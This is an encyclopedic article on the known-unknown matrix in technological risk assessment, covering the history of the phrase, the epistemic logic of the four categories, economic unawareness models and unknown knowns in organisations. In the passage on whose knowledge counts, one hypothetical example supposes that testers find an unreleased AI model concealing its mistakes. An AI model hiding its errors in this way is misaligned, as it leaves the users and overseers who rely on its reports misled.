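# Known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns as a way to classify technological risk

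## Where the four categories come from

The known-unknown matrix sorts things by whether a person or group knows them and whether that person or group is aware of knowing or not knowing them. The answers give four categories, which people who assess technological risk use to sort the dangers of a technology. Most readers will have met the scheme through Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary who made "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002, though American engineers had by then been using the phrase for more than thirty years.

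Here is the matrix with a hazard from an ordinary house in each cell.

| | The household knows | The household does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **and is aware of it** | **Known known:** the kettle can scald, and everyone takes care with it. | **Known unknown:** the wiring is sixty years old. Nobody can tell whether it is safe, and the owners keep meaning to call an electrician. |
| **and is unaware of it** | **Unknown known:** the lodger took the battery out of the smoke alarm last winter. Nobody thinks of this when the family leaves a heater on overnight. | **Unknown unknown:** the boiler leaks carbon monoxide, and nobody in the house has ever heard of that gas. |

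A known known is something a person or group knows that it knows. A known unknown is a question they know they cannot yet answer. An unknown known is something that all or part of the group knows, but that nobody recognises or uses when making a decision. An unknown unknown is something they do not know and are not aware of not knowing. The category depends on whose knowledge is being classified. A heating engineer who walked into a house would, within minutes, put its boiler in a different category from the one the residents had chosen.

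A leaking boiler is a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm. Risk combines the chance that a hazard causes harm with how bad the harm would be, so the same boiler in an empty house poses much less risk. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, covers outcomes to which nobody can attach well-founded probabilities. An insurer with records of many thousands of house fires can reasonably estimate the probability of another. The owner of a one-off heating system, built last year to a new design, can list ways it might fail but has no good basis for estimating how likely they are. Known unknowns include both outcomes with well-founded probabilities and outcomes without them. An unknown unknown is an event nobody has yet thought of, so nobody can try to estimate its probability.

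### Four kinds of men, and a window

The idea of pairing knowledge with awareness of knowledge is much older than its use in engineering. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, reported an epigram by the scholar al-Khalil ibn Ahmad al-Farahidi on four kinds of men. English writers have quoted versions of it since the nineteenth century as an anonymous proverb, usually Persian or Arabic. The man who knows, and knows that he knows, is wise and should be followed. The man who knows, but does not know that he knows, is asleep and needs waking. The man who does not know, and knows that he does not, needs a teacher. The man who does not know, and does not know that he does not, is a fool to be avoided. These match the four categories, but the epigram assigns each person permanently to one of them, whereas the same engineer can understand engines well and not realize how little he knows about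 brakes.

Two American psychologists, Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham, drew a related grid in 1955, which they called the Johari window. It sorts a person's behaviour and motives by whether the person is aware of them and whether other people are. The window compares what two parties know, while the matrix compares what one party knows with that party's awareness of it. The two grids are similar when applied to hazards, because a household or a company consists of many parties, and what the lodger knows about the smoke alarm doesn't help the family unless they know it too. The resemblance doesn't prove that the engineers of the 1960s borrowed from either the window or the epigram.

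### Unk-unks in weapons contracts

The phrase "unknown unknowns" appeared occasionally before it became established in a particular profession. In *unknown unknowns*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Jonathan Lighter (2011) reported a possible use in a 1950 social work journal but could not confirm it. The biochemist Melvin Calvin used both "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" in a 1962 commencement address.

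"Unknown unknowns" became a working term in American weapons procurement for financial reasons. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker remarked that the developers of a complex weapon face two kinds of technical problem, the known unknowns and the unknown unknowns. The same year the Aerospace Industries Association, the contractors' trade body, sponsored a study of why weapons kept arriving late and over budget. Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell took part. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the official history of the US defense secretary's department, Drake argued that a contractor can estimate with considerable precision the cost of technological unknowns that it is aware of and believes it can solve. He thought "unanticipated unknowns" mattered more, because a contractor cannot estimate their cost at all.

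Drake's example was the C-5A, a very large Air Force transport plane. Brakes of standard carbon or alloy steel turned out to be inadequate for it, and the engineers had to develop new ones from beryllium. Suppose they had asked at the start whether steel brakes would be adequate. To use invented figures, they might have put the chance of failure at three in ten and the cost of an alternative at $10 million, and added $3 million to the bid. That allowance could easily be wrong, but someone could argue about it and improve it. If nobody asks the question, the bid includes nothing for replacement brakes, whatever they end up costing. Drake argued that an error in one estimate grew as development and production went on, so that nothing could "crumble the pyramid so rapidly and thoroughly" as an important unanticipated unknown.

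This mattered more because the Pentagon of the 1960s had moved towards fixed-price contracts instead of paying whatever the work cost. Under "total package procurement", a company committed itself to a price for both development and production before it had developed anything. Lighter's earliest confirmed example of the phrase, from a 1969 Senate hearing, is a complaint that production costs were difficult to fix while engineering development, with its "unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", still lay ahead. Acquisition Talk's *You can’t place a price on an unknown* (2021) reproduces Gilbert Fitzhugh's Senate testimony from December 1971. Fitzhugh, who chaired a presidential panel on defense, made the point more generally, calling it axiomatic that "one cannot place a price on an unknown", above all when development may take ten years. He then drew Drake's distinction between unknowns that research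 engineers can plan for from experience and the surprises that always seem to come up, "familiarly known as unk-unks".

The Pentagon had tried to deal with the problem through a 1965 directive that barred it from signing engineering development contracts until the basic technology was sufficiently established. Drake replied that no procedure could guarantee this for a project of more than trivial size, and that every project the trade association reviewed had needed substantial technical revision during engineering development.

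Some analysts concluded that buyers should stop trying to forecast surprises and instead find them early, when they would cost less to fix. In a 1963 study for the Air Force, recounted by the OSD Historical Office, analysts at the research organisation RAND reviewed twelve aircraft programmes. Of the Air Force's six most recent fighters, four had ended up with engines other than those planned and five with substantially modified airframes. The worst case was the F-102 interceptor. Its maker, Convair, had tooled up to build 125 a month when it became clear that drag on the wing was holding the plane below the speed of sound. The redesign made 20,000 of Convair's 30,000 tools useless. RAND advised building and flying prototypes before committing to production. Unlike a contingency fund, a prototype does not require anyone to guess what will go wrong. But the Pentagon objected in 1966 that some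 faults appear only in production or in service, as it had found with ship-launched missiles, whose repairs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The contractors' account calls for caution, because a company that has underbid has every incentive to describe the overrun as something nobody could have foreseen. The estimated cost of the Mark II, an electronics system for the F-111 fighter-bomber, rose from $425 million in June 1966 to $1.09 billion in January 1968. William George, of the Pentagon comptroller's office, reviewed the programme that May and found none of the usual causes of overruns, such as major unexpected problems. One of his explanations was that both the Air Force and Autonetics, the contractor, had been too optimistic about costs, while aggressive competition pushed the bids down. He even surmised that Autonetics had known what it was getting into. If so, the shortfall was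 never an unknown unknown, at least to Autonetics. The label fits the C-5A's brakes much better, but an outsider who sees only the overrun cannot easily tell the two cases apart.

The abbreviation nevertheless caught on quickly. *Fortune* used "unk-unks" in a headline about the aircraft maker Lockheed in August 1969, and *Time* wrote in March 1970 that the aerospace industry had a severe problem with them. According to the Double-Tongued Dictionary's entry for *unk-unk*, the word spread from aerospace engineering into military, government and corporate use. It was also common inside NASA, the US space agency.

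By 1979 the distinction was being applied to public safety. E. D'Appolonia, a consulting engineer from Pittsburgh, gave evidence on waste disposal to British Columbia's royal commission on uranium mining. The concern was that conditions discovered only during construction or operation could harm the environment and public health. D'Appolonia sorted these conditions into known unknowns, which engineers can anticipate from past experience but cannot quantify, and unknown unknowns, which neither experience nor theory gives any reason to expect. D'Appolonia thought unknown unknowns posed a potentially greater risk because nobody could anticipate them.

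D'Appolonia used nearly the same words as Drake for a different kind of unknown. A company could price Drake's recognised unknowns with some precision, but D'Appolonia's known unknowns had no numbers attached, which makes them cases of Knightian uncertainty. D'Appolonia's version probably describes most hazards from a new technology better. A uranium waste site, for example, has to stay safe for a very long time, and there is no long record of failures at earlier sites. Without numbers, identifying an unknown is only the first step towards budgeting for it.

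### The Comet

Writers on aviation used the de Havilland Comet, the British jet airliner that broke up in flight in the early 1950s, as their example of an unknown unknown. John Newhouse did so in *The New Yorker* in 1982. Metal fatigue caused the breakups. Repeated loads slowly crack metal, even when it could bear any one of them without harm. A high-flying jet needs a pressurised cabin, and each flight stretches the cabin wall and lets it relax again.

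After a Comet exploded over the Mediterranean, the whole fleet stopped flying and engineers tested a complete aircraft. According to the University of Houston, they varied the cabin pressure hydraulically while flexing the wings, and after about 3,000 cycles a crack appeared near a cabin window and quickly spread. The designers had overlooked how stress concentrates at the rivet holes there. A safe Comet with new windows went into service in 1958.

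Whether the Comet counts as an unknown unknown depends on how finely one describes the hazard and whose knowledge one counts. In 1948 Nevil Shute, a novelist who had worked as an engineer at de Havilland, published *No Highway*, whose plot turns on fatigue in a fictional airliner called the Reindeer. John Lienhard, of the University of Houston, favours the historian Henry Petroski's explanation that Shute followed sound engineering instincts and so anticipated what later happened to the Comet. At least one engineer had therefore imagined fatigue in airliners in some detail. The Comet's designers had missed something narrower, which was how much stress built up around particular holes.

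### Rumsfeld's three categories

Rumsfeld got the phrase indirectly from engineers. In the author's note to his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he recalls first hearing a variant of it in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on the ballistic missile threat. The commission was worried about faulty inferences, not cost. Some intelligence briefers who had no information about a possible activity in another country concluded that it was not happening. In some cases the missiles in question later proved more advanced than the briefers had thought.

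The same worry was behind Rumsfeld's famous remark. At a Pentagon briefing on 12 February 2002, a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that there was no evidence of a direct link. Errol Morris, who made a documentary about Rumsfeld, identified the reporter as Jim Miklaszewski of NBC in an interview carried by NPR Illinois (2014). According to CNN's rush transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld replied that reports of something not having happened always interested him, because "there are known knowns. There are things we know we know." He then described known unknowns and, last, unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", which he said had historically tended to be the difficult ones.

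A reporter immediately asked whether this was an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld declined to say which category it belonged to. It cannot have been an unknown unknown, because someone had just asked the question aloud and everyone in the room knew that it was open. KMWorld's *Beyond the Unknown Unknowns* makes the same observation. Towards the end of the briefing, another reporter objected that the original question was only whether Rumsfeld knew of any evidence, not about anything unknowable. Rumsfeld answered that he could equally have said that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

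That maxim is half right, which matters for any new technology. If nobody has looked for a harm, the lack of reports is almost no evidence about whether it exists, a point the missile commission's briefers had apparently forgotten. If people have looked hard where the harm would show, finding nothing is some evidence that it is not there, and a better search makes that evidence stronger. The reporters at the Pentagon were in effect insisting on this second point.

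Rumsfeld named three of the four categories and left out the unknown knowns. Herb Lin, a scholar of cyber policy at Stanford, pointed out the omission in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2021) and argued that this category causes the most trouble, though writers disagree on what belongs in it. Seong Dae Kim writes in *Characterizing unknown unknowns* (2012), a paper for project managers, that the full set of four came into general use only after the briefing. Project managers usually use the word "risks" to mean the known unknowns, and Kim adds that the standard methods of project risk management do not account for the unknown unknowns.

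## Defining the four categories exactly

Writers can disagree about what counts as an unknown known partly because the everyday wording of the four categories is imprecise. Logicians have a notation for knowledge that makes the wording exact, so they can settle some questions about the matrix by proof.

The letter h stands for a statement about a hazard, such as "the boiler leaks carbon monoxide". K means "the agent knows that", where the agent is a person or a group, so Kh means that the agent knows the boiler leaks carbon monoxide. I means "the agent is ignorant whether", so Ih means that the agent knows neither h nor its negation, "the boiler does not leak carbon monoxide". The letters can be combined, so KKh means that the agent knows that it knows h, and KIh means that it knows that it is ignorant whether h is true.

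| Category | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Kh and KKh | The agent knows h, and knows that it does. |
| Unknown known | Kh and not KKh | The agent knows h, but does not know that it does. |
| Known unknown | Ih and KIh | The agent is ignorant whether h, and knows that it is. |
| Unknown unknown | Ih and not KIh | The agent is ignorant whether h, but does not know that it is. |

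Every question of the form "h or not?" falls into exactly one cell. The agent either knows the answer or does not, and either way it knows this about itself or does not. (If the boiler is in fact sound and the agent knows it, "the boiler is sound" takes the place of h.)

There is more than one way to define I. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (Fan 2025) notes that some philosophers call a person ignorant of h whenever the person does not know h, and others only when the person has no true belief in h. On the second view, a family that believed its wiring was sound because of a lucky guess would not be ignorant of it. Logicians usually call a person ignorant when the person knows neither that h is true nor that it is false. This definition suits hazards best, because a risk assessor starts with a question and wants an answer. *Ignorance*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a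 book by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, draws a similar contrast between failing to know a truth and being unable to answer a question.

The fourth cell, unknown unknowns, contains both possibilities that nobody has considered and mistaken knowns, which are false beliefs treated as knowledge. Suppose a boiler leaks but its owners are convinced that it is sound. They don't know that it leaks, and they don't know that it is sound, because nobody can know a falsehood. They therefore don't know whether it leaks, and they don't know that they don't know. By the definition, the leak is an unknown unknown for them, just as it is for a family that has never heard of carbon monoxide.

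### Two principles that would empty two cells

An unknown known exists only if someone can know a thing without knowing that they know it. According to the KK principle, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, so if the principle is right, a single person has no unknown knowns. In *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, San counts Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Locke among the principle's defenders. It has since fallen into disrepute, largely because of an argument about margins of error that the philosopher Timothy Williamson published in 2000.

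Suppose an inspector judges by eye whether a crack in a pipe is under the limit of 10 millimetres, and her estimate can be off by up to 2 millimetres either way. She knows that the crack is within the limit only if it would still be within it with 2 millimetres added, so only if it is under 8. By the same reasoning, she knows that she knows this only if the crack is under 6. A crack of 7 millimetres is therefore an unknown known: she knows that it is within the limit, but she cannot tell that she knows. Each further level of knowing requires the crack to be another 2 millimetres shorter. This is why the principle can seem to require a "maximally strong epistemic position" of anyone who knows anything, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* puts it.

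The dispute depends partly on what knowledge is. On internalist theories, people know something when they have good enough reasons for it and can tell this by reflection, which makes the KK principle attractive. On externalist theories, a true belief from a reliable process can count as knowledge. A mechanic with a reliable ear for failing bearings may then know that a bearing is failing without having any idea how reliable that ear is.

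A group, such as an organisation, can have unknown knowns even if Williamson's argument against the KK principle fails. The lodger who took the battery out of the smoke alarm knows that he knows it's missing, as the KK principle requires, but the family can still fail to know that anyone in the house has this information.

Negative introspection is the principle that anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it. This principle would empty the fourth cell, unknown unknowns. Suppose an agent is ignorant whether h, meaning that it knows neither h nor the negation of h. By the principle, it knows that it does not know either one. It therefore knows that it is ignorant whether h, which makes h a known unknown.

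San reports that nearly everyone rejects negative introspection, including most defenders of the KK principle. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, take a counterexample from the economist Oliver Hart, who had a house built and did not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. He didn't know that the regulations would rule it out, and it would be absurd to add that he knew he didn't know this.

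Suppose that whoever knows h could possibly know that they know it, and that whoever does not know h could possibly know that they do not. These two assumptions sound much weaker than the KK principle and negative introspection, but San proves that together they imply both. Anyone who believes that unknown unknowns exist must therefore reject at least one of the assumptions, and accept that there can be facts about what a person knows, or doesn't know, that the person could not possibly know.

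### Why nobody can name their own unknown unknowns

Nobody can know that a particular h is an unknown unknown for them. The proof needs only two facts: anyone who knows an "and" statement knows both of its parts, and whatever anyone knows is true.

1. Suppose K(Ih and not KIh).
2. Then KIh and K(not KIh), because the agent knows both parts.
3. Then KIh and not KIh, because knowledge is true. This is a contradiction.

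The proof uses neither the KK principle nor negative introspection, so it holds however the disputes over them are resolved. Fan follows the philosopher Kit Fine in calling the fourth cell "Rumsfeld ignorance", and observes that it has the form "this is so, and I do not know that it is so". The same steps lead to the Church–Fitch theorem, which San sets out: if every truth could be known, every truth would already be known by somebody.

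The restriction applies only to an agent's own present ignorance. A heating engineer can know that the leak is an unknown unknown for the family downstairs, and a year later the family can know that it used to be one for them. But a company that lists specific risks as "our unknown unknowns" has misclassified them, because it must be aware of a risk to list it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the possibility that a person can coherently claim ignorance of something specific, such as whether Betty has a Buick. A person can, but whether Betty has a Buick is then a known unknown for them.

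The proof does not rule out knowing that the fourth cell is not empty, because it needs a specific h and the claim "some h is an unknown unknown for me" names none. An author who found misprints in each of her last ten books has good reason to expect some in the eleventh, even though she has corrected every one she knows of. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, calls the claim that there are things we do not know "as secure a piece of knowledge as there is".

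However, that claim is about ignorance in general, and it would be true even if every unknown were a known unknown. Knowing that some of our ignorance is unrecognised takes further evidence, usually a record of past surprises. Drake had such a record in the trade association's review of weapons projects. A record like this is a reason to expect more surprises, but estimating how many requires separate methods.

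In 2018 Fine proved a stronger result from stronger assumptions. He assumed that the agent reasons flawlessly, that knowledge is true and that the KK principle holds, a combination that logicians call S4. An agent is second-order ignorant whether h, written IIh, if it is ignorant whether it is ignorant whether h. A manager who answers a safety question with "I don't know whether we know that" is claiming that the company is second-order ignorant. Fine's theorem, as Fan restates it, is that no agent can know that it is second-order ignorant.

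An agent that is second-order ignorant whether h must also be ignorant whether h. If it knew the answer, it would know by the KK principle that it knew, and so would know that it was not ignorant. Since it is ignorant and does not know that it is, h is an unknown unknown for it. An agent that knew of its second-order ignorance could follow the same steps and conclude that h was an unknown unknown for it, which the three-line proof rules out. On Fine's assumptions, then, the manager's answer may be true of the company, but the company can never know that it is.

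The inspector example shows how much Fine's theorem depends on the KK principle. Suppose the crack is 9 millimetres long. She is ignorant of whether it is under 10, because as far as she can see it might be 11. She doesn't know that she is ignorant, because it might also be 7, and then she would know it was within the limit. But she does know that she can't tell whether she is ignorant, because that would be true at any length from 7 to 11 millimetres. Fine's theorem rules out this last piece of knowledge. The example is simplified, since a real inspector would know her own eyesight and would often recognise when a crack was too close to the limit to judge. Anyone who thinks that a single person can have unknown knowns has given up the KK principle and so can't use Fine's theorem either, though the three-line proof still holds.

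*We Don't Know We Don't Know*, a reply to Fine, accepts that such ignorance is unknowable but argues that people can still justifiably assert it. In its logic, an assertion is justified when a proof of it exists. The existence of a proof doesn't imply that the agent knows the conclusion, only that nobody knows the opposite. How much this helps seems to depend on who has the proof. A public inquiry can prove that a company is ignorant of its own ignorance, but if the company reads and understands the proof, it will ordinarily come to know the conclusion, and the contradiction returns.

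### Being unsure and being unaware

Under these definitions, a family that is wrong about its boiler falls in the same category as one that has never thought about carbon monoxide. Economists use "unawareness" only for the second case, never having considered a possibility. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and places it one step beyond Knightian uncertainty because the person cannot even list all the relevant possibilities.

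A person stops being unaware of something when asked about it directly. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor who, fifty years before they wrote, was unaware of the possibility of AIDS, in the sense that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have realized that she did not know, and AIDS would have become a known unknown for her.

Economists usually represent what people know with a state-space model, which has a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be, and a rule for which states a person considers possible in each one. The person knows something if it is true in every state they consider possible. Dekel and colleagues asked whether such a model can represent unawareness, and started with a Sherlock Holmes example that has three states. In the first, a man breaks in at night and the dog barks. In the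 second, a strange dog gets in and the cat howls. In the third, neither gets in and the house is silent. When Watson hears nothing, he fails to infer that neither got in, so he still considers all three states possible. He therefore does not know that there was a man in the house. He also does not know that he doesn't know this, because he has not ruled out the first state, in which he hears the dog bark and does know.

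This looks like unawareness, and some economists had proposed to model it that way. But when Dekel and colleagues worked through Watson's knowledge level by level, they found him aware that he was unaware of a human intruder. They thought it plausible that Watson might know there was *something* he was unaware of, but unreasonable that he should know exactly what. They then proposed three axioms for any sensible notion of being unaware of an event E:

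- **Plausibility:** someone who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it.
- **KU introspection:** nobody ever knows that they are unaware of E.
- **AU introspection:** someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Together they rule out unawareness in a standard model, though each sounds harmless. Suppose a person is unaware of E. AU introspection implies that they are also unaware of being unaware of E. Plausibility then implies that they do not know that they do not know that they are unaware of E. But KU introspection implies that, in every state of the model, they do not know that they are unaware of E. The person therefore fails to know something that is true in every state. People in standard models know everything that is true in every state, so none of them can be unaware of anything.

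Weakening the model doesn't help much. If people can fail to know something that holds in every state, but still know whatever follows from anything they know, then a person who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. If we instead assume only that people recognise trivial truths, such as "if h, then h", about things they are aware of, then a person who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything.

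Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the agent's own. Risk assessments can have the same fault. Suppose an analyst lists twenty accident scenarios and asks plant managers how likely each one is. The analyst will learn a good deal about what the managers are unsure of, but not which scenarios they had never thought of, because the managers have now read all twenty.

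In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004, final version 2006), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper repaired the model by using many state spaces instead of one. A rich space has the vocabulary to describe everything that matters, while poorer spaces lack some of it. The states a person considers possible can belong to a poorer space than the true state does. If E cannot be expressed in that space, the person considers neither E nor its negation, and so is unaware of E.

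Their example, with round numbers from Schipper, is the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100 each. The owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off the price but has never thought of a possible innovation that would add $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The full space has four states, covering every combination of lawsuit and innovation. The owner's space has only two, lawsuit or no lawsuit, and the buyer's also has two, innovation or no innovation. The owner is happy to sell at $100 because they see a share as worth $80 or $100, and the buyer is happy to pay that because they see it as worth $100 or $120. Standard models rule out this kind of trade between rational people when it rests only on differences in information.

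Negative introspection returns in a restricted form in this model. If a person does not know E, but is aware of the matter, then they know that they do not know it. Every gap that someone has thought about is therefore a known unknown, and only unawareness produces unknown unknowns. The model gets this result by leaving out unknown knowns and mistaken knowns, both of which are common in real organisations. No single person in the model has unknown knowns, because Heifetz and colleagues keep the KK principle. There are no mistaken knowns, because no one ever rules out the truth, as far as their vocabulary can express it.

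Fritz and Lederman (2016) question whether the original model needed replacing. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, they argue that people have misinterpreted the 1998 theorem. They distinguish three notions of awareness and conclude that standard models may fail for one of them but can represent the other two quite simply. Both sides accept that people fail to think of things, but they disagree about which mathematical tools to use.

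### When, by whom and under what description

K always belongs to somebody at a particular time, and h is always one particular wording of a hazard. Changing the person, the time or the wording can move a hazard to another cell.

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows how time affects the classification of a risk. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley presented the first CFC refrigerant to the American Chemical Society. He inhaled a lungful and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. These were sensible things to check, because earlier refrigerants had been poisonous or flammable. In the same year Sydney Chapman published a theory of how sunlight forms ozone in the upper atmosphere. Nobody connected the refrigerant with the theory, so damage to the ozone layer from CFCs was an unknown unknown for both men.

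In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere unchanged, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. From then on the damage was a known unknown, and chemists argued about its size. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16 percent, and in 1984 it estimated only 2 to 4 percent. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Severe loss over Antarctica was now a known known. Over the next few years, measurements from aircraft tied the loss to chlorine, and it became a known known that CFCs were the cause.

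The hole had still come as a surprise after ten years of research on whether CFCs could thin the ozone layer. The models of the early 1980s left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds, which greatly speed up ozone loss near the pole. In 1984, "CFCs may thin the ozone layer" was a known unknown, while "a hole will open over Antarctica every spring" was an unknown unknown to nearly everyone working on the problem.

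A hazard's category also depends on whose knowledge is being classified. On the day of the sale, the lawsuit is a known unknown for the owner of the firm and an unknown unknown for the buyer. Bengio and Stix (2025) warn in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* that AI development inside technology companies, much of it private, is a serious threat to society. Suppose that a company's testers find that an unreleased model conceals its mistakes. This is a known known for the testers. It is a known unknown for a regulator who knows that the company has unreleased models and wonders whether they deceive people, and an unknown unknown for someone who has no idea that such models exist. This kind of unknown unknown calls for disclosure rather than research, since the testers already have the information. A classification should therefore state whose knowledge it describes before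 anyone uses it to choose a response.

Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, shows the effect of wording most clearly. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and thought anything from 4 to 8 was possible, but the actual yield was 15. Of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, they relied on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, and treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as practically inert. Under very fast neutrons, lithium-7 also produced tritium. Fallout sickened people on Rongelap and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

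"The yield may differ from the prediction" was a known unknown, and the designers had put a range on it. "Lithium-7 will add enormously to the yield" was an unknown unknown, either because nobody had considered the idea (unawareness) or because someone had considered and dismissed it (a mistaken known). Almost any accident can be put in either category by changing the wording. "Something may go wrong" covers every disaster in advance, but a detailed enough account of the mechanism makes every disaster unforeseeable, which gives a contractor explaining an overrun a reason to prefer the detailed account.

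A reasonable rule is to describe the hazard at the level of detail that affects the decision. The people who decided how far to keep islanders and boats from Bikini needed an upper limit on the yield. They could have asked whether 8 megatons was too low without knowing anything about lithium-7.

### Knowledge in degrees

The definitions allow only for knowing and not knowing, but knowledge seems to come in degrees. An engineer may be 60, 90 or 99.9 percent sure that a valve will hold. One could replace K with a probability threshold. An agent would then count as knowing h if it gave h a probability of at least 95 percent, and as ignorant whether h if the probability lay between 5 and 95 percent.

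This version keeps the distinction between settled and open questions and also shows progress. A test that raises the engineer's confidence in the valve from 50 to 90 percent may be worth a lot of money, yet in the original matrix the valve is a known unknown both before and after the test. The graded version also lets someone compare two known unknowns and deal with the more dangerous one first.

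But it drops the requirement that knowledge be true. The owners who are 99 percent sure that their leaking boiler is sound now count as knowing that it is. Their mistake moves from the fourth cell to the first, the known knowns, where nobody will look for it. The three-line proof also no longer works as it stands, because its last line relied on knowledge being true.

If a known known is any claim held with confidence above some threshold, several known knowns can combine into a claim that isn't one. Someone who knows that each of twenty valves will hold can conclude, and so know, that all of them will. But someone who is 99 percent sure of each valve, and thinks that they fail independently, should be only about 82 percent sure that all twenty will hold, which is too low if the threshold is, say, 95 percent.

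The fourth cell, unknown unknowns, is affected most. If people can always tell how confident they are, they can always tell when their confidence lies between 5 and 95 percent. Every unknown is then a known unknown, which indirectly reintroduces negative introspection. The fourth cell is left with only unawareness, which probabilities cannot express, because a person assigns no probability at all to a possibility they have never considered. Assigning it zero would be a very confident judgment. The person can reserve some probability for "something not on my list", but this doesn't indicate what that something is.

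Probabilities are therefore most useful within the known-unknown category, where they separate the technical problems that Drake thought a contractor could price from the problems at D'Appolonia's waste sites, which nobody could quantify.

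## Unknown knowns: knowledge that exists and goes unused

Dealing with an unknown known means getting information that someone already has to the decision-makers, or getting them to act on it. Writers agree on little else about the term. They have used it for repressed beliefs, skills people can't put into words, lost memos and unwelcome facts, and a remedy for lost memos won't help with repressed beliefs.

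### What writers have meant by it

In his 2004 essay *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture*, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek added the category Rumsfeld had left out. He used "unknown knowns" for beliefs and practices that people pretend not to know about even though their public values rest on them, and he compared them to the Freudian unconscious. His example was Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers photographed themselves humiliating prisoners. The pictures reminded him of the hazing rituals that occasionally come to light at American army bases and schools, and he concluded that the abuse expressed something in the culture.

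This is hard to check, because anyone who denies holding a disavowed belief is doing what the theory predicts. But an investigator could check another point Žižek mentions, that the Red Cross had been sending the Pentagon reports of abuse in Iraqi military prisons for months before the scandal, and that officials had ignored them.

Tacit knowledge is judgment or skill that a person has but cannot put into words. The philosopher Ann Kerwin called this "things we do not know we know" in *None too solid* (1993), a map of medical ignorance, and listed error, taboo and denial separately. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before any reading on the chart has changed, but be unable to explain how. *Polanyi's tacit knowing and the relevance of epistemology to clinical medicine* (2010) argues that routine medical decisions draw on more complicated information than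 standard accounts of medical reasoning suggest. A hospital can't put the nurse's hunch on a checklist, but it can let a worried nurse call a doctor without giving a reason.

The usual case in organisations is simpler. One part knows something that another part needs to know but doesn't. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memorandum expressing concern about Middle Eastern students at American flight schools. According to The New York Review of Books, two of the September 11 hijackers had meanwhile been living openly in San Diego for more than a year, and the CIA was slow to alert the FBI to them. The government as a whole did not bring this information together.

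Christopher Daase and Oliver Kessler, in *Knowns and Unknowns in the 'War on Terror'* (2007), added "what we do not like to know" to the things people know, do not know and cannot know. They argued that the relationship among these four categories frames political decisions. Their phrase covers two different situations. A minister who reads a bleak report and ignores it has an unknown known, while one who refuses to commission the report is choosing to keep a known unknown.

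Lin defines unknown knowns most broadly, including things people have forgotten, deliberately ignore, wish were untrue or no longer fear. He observes that most people know logging in with a password and a second check is safer than using a password alone, yet the password alone is still much more common. Lin thinks unknown knowns are the hardest category to deal with because discovery doesn't help. Science is fairly good at producing reliable information, but nobody has a comparably good method for getting people to use it. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since airlines have had success with checklists and confidential reporting.

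Under the broad definition, an unknown known is knowledge that nobody recognises or uses when making a decision. This includes the cases of the nurse, the Phoenix memorandum and the report in the drawer. It includes Žižek's disavowed beliefs only where there is independent evidence that people hold them.

### Rumsfeld's other definition, and mistaken knowns

Rumsfeld eventually defined the fourth category twice, and the two definitions contradict each other. In one of his memos, he defined unknown knowns as things people think they know that turn out to be wrong. Errol Morris took the title of his 2013 documentary, *The Unknown Known*, from that memo. According to Slate (2014), Rumsfeld read the memo aloud on camera and then said he had meant the opposite, things that people know without realising it. In *9 Questions for Errol Morris*, Wiener asked about the switch. Morris said that the memo's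 version was humble because it allowed that Rumsfeld might be wrong, while the later version suggested to him a man who thought he knew more than he realised and perhaps didn't need to listen to anybody.

Only the later version describes an unknown known. The memo describes a mistaken known, which is a false belief taken for knowledge, such as the owners' conviction that their leaking boiler was sound.

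The matrix has no separate cell for mistaken knowns. Smithson (2019), in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, calls them "false convictions" and classes them as unknown unknowns, as the formal definitions do. But he thinks the distinction between false conviction and complete unawareness is probably the most important one within that category. Kerwin avoided the problem by giving error its own category.

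The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A person who has never thought of a hazard may need only to hear it mentioned, but someone with a false conviction has already heard of it and dismissed it. Smithson suggests asking people to explain how the thing works. He cites Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who found in 2002 that people most overestimate their understanding of how natural processes and devices work. Smithson thinks this happens mainly because a shallow understanding is usually good enough and people are rarely asked to explain their beliefs in depth. A safety manager who is wrongly certain that a valve works might discover her mistake while explaining it to a new colleague.

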